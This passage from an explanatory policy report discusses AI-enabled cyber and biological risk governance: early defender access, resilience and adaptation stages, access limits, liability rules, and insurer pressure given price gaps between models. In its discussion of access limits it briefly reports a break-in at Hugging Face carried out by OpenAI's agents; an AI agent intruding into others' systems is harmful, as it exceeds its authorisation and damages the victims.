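Developers can lengthen this period by giving defenders access first. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but limited it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later. But after a flaw is found, every affected computer still has to be repaired, and attackers can learn from a published fix, as the Firefox experiment showed.

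### Resilience and adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into stages. Somebody develops a model, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Audits and disclosure mostly affect the first two stages. "Adaptation" covers measures at the later stages, which work whoever built the model:

- **Avoidance** makes dangerous use harder or less attractive. Better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute hackers across borders are examples.
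- **Defence** stops dangerous use from succeeding, for instance when a power company uses AI to find its own weak points.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after an attack succeeds, through spare equipment, rapid repair plans and compensation.

In the example of eleven developers, adaptation that halved the chance of a disaster from any of them would reduce the total risk from 28% to about 14%, while halving only the audited developers' risk reduced it to 24%. Adaptation may cost far more, because it means changing thousands of hospitals and power companies instead of ten AI developers. It also has weak points, since one supplier that ignores updates can let an attacker into many of its customers' systems.

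Support for this approach has grown. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, made resilience a fourth main area of research alongside risk assessment, safe development and control. They concluded from the growing number of incidents that prevention alone was not enough. The Federation of American Scientists warns, however, that resilience should not excuse preventable risks.

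### Limits on access

The Federation of American Scientists proposes delaying and restricting broad access to AI abilities that favour attackers. A delay helps against hacking because defenders can fix vulnerabilities in the meantime. It helps less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer than the delay. Casper and colleagues describe filtering dangerous material out of the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open model. They also recommend worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop a lone attacker regardless of which model they had used.

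Limits also keep tools from defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI says this is overstated because attackers move faster than defenders. Both could be right, since a specialist AI company can adopt a new defence much faster than a hospital can.

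Bernardi and colleagues point out that as training gets cheaper, a rule that applies above a fixed level of ability will cover smaller and smaller developers, and eventually perhaps individuals. Enforcing it would then require intrusive surveillance. A rule that covers only the most capable models of the day would remain practical, but society would have to adapt to the dangerous abilities of models the rule no longer covers.

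### Liability, buyers and insurers

Liability could reach some outsiders, but its effect depends on the rule courts apply. Under strict liability, whoever causes a failure compensates the victim, however careful either of them was. Varian shows that this does not generally produce the right level of care in weakest-link cases. A hospital that expected a developer to pay for every breach would have less reason to install updates, and one neglected server might let an attacker in. He recommends a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less than the required care. Norms and audit standards could help courts decide how much care to require. No rule will recover much from a thief who has no money, and a foreign developer may be out of reach, but courts could hold local businesses responsible if they carelessly built products on an unchecked model.

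Buyers and insurers can put pressure on developers that no law covers. Card networks such as Visa require shops that accept cards to meet a shared security standard. Similarly, a hospital group could refuse software built on a model that nobody had tested for malicious retraining, and an insurer could charge more to cover it. Moonshot sells access to its models as well as releasing weights, so it has a reason to want such customers.

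Insurers will find it harder to steer businesses toward checked models if unchecked ones are cheaper. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. If the gap were the same for ordinary work, a business with 100,000 tasks a year would save about $1.2 million by choosing the cheaper model. To persuade it to choose a checked model instead, an insurer would have to offer a discount of at least that much.
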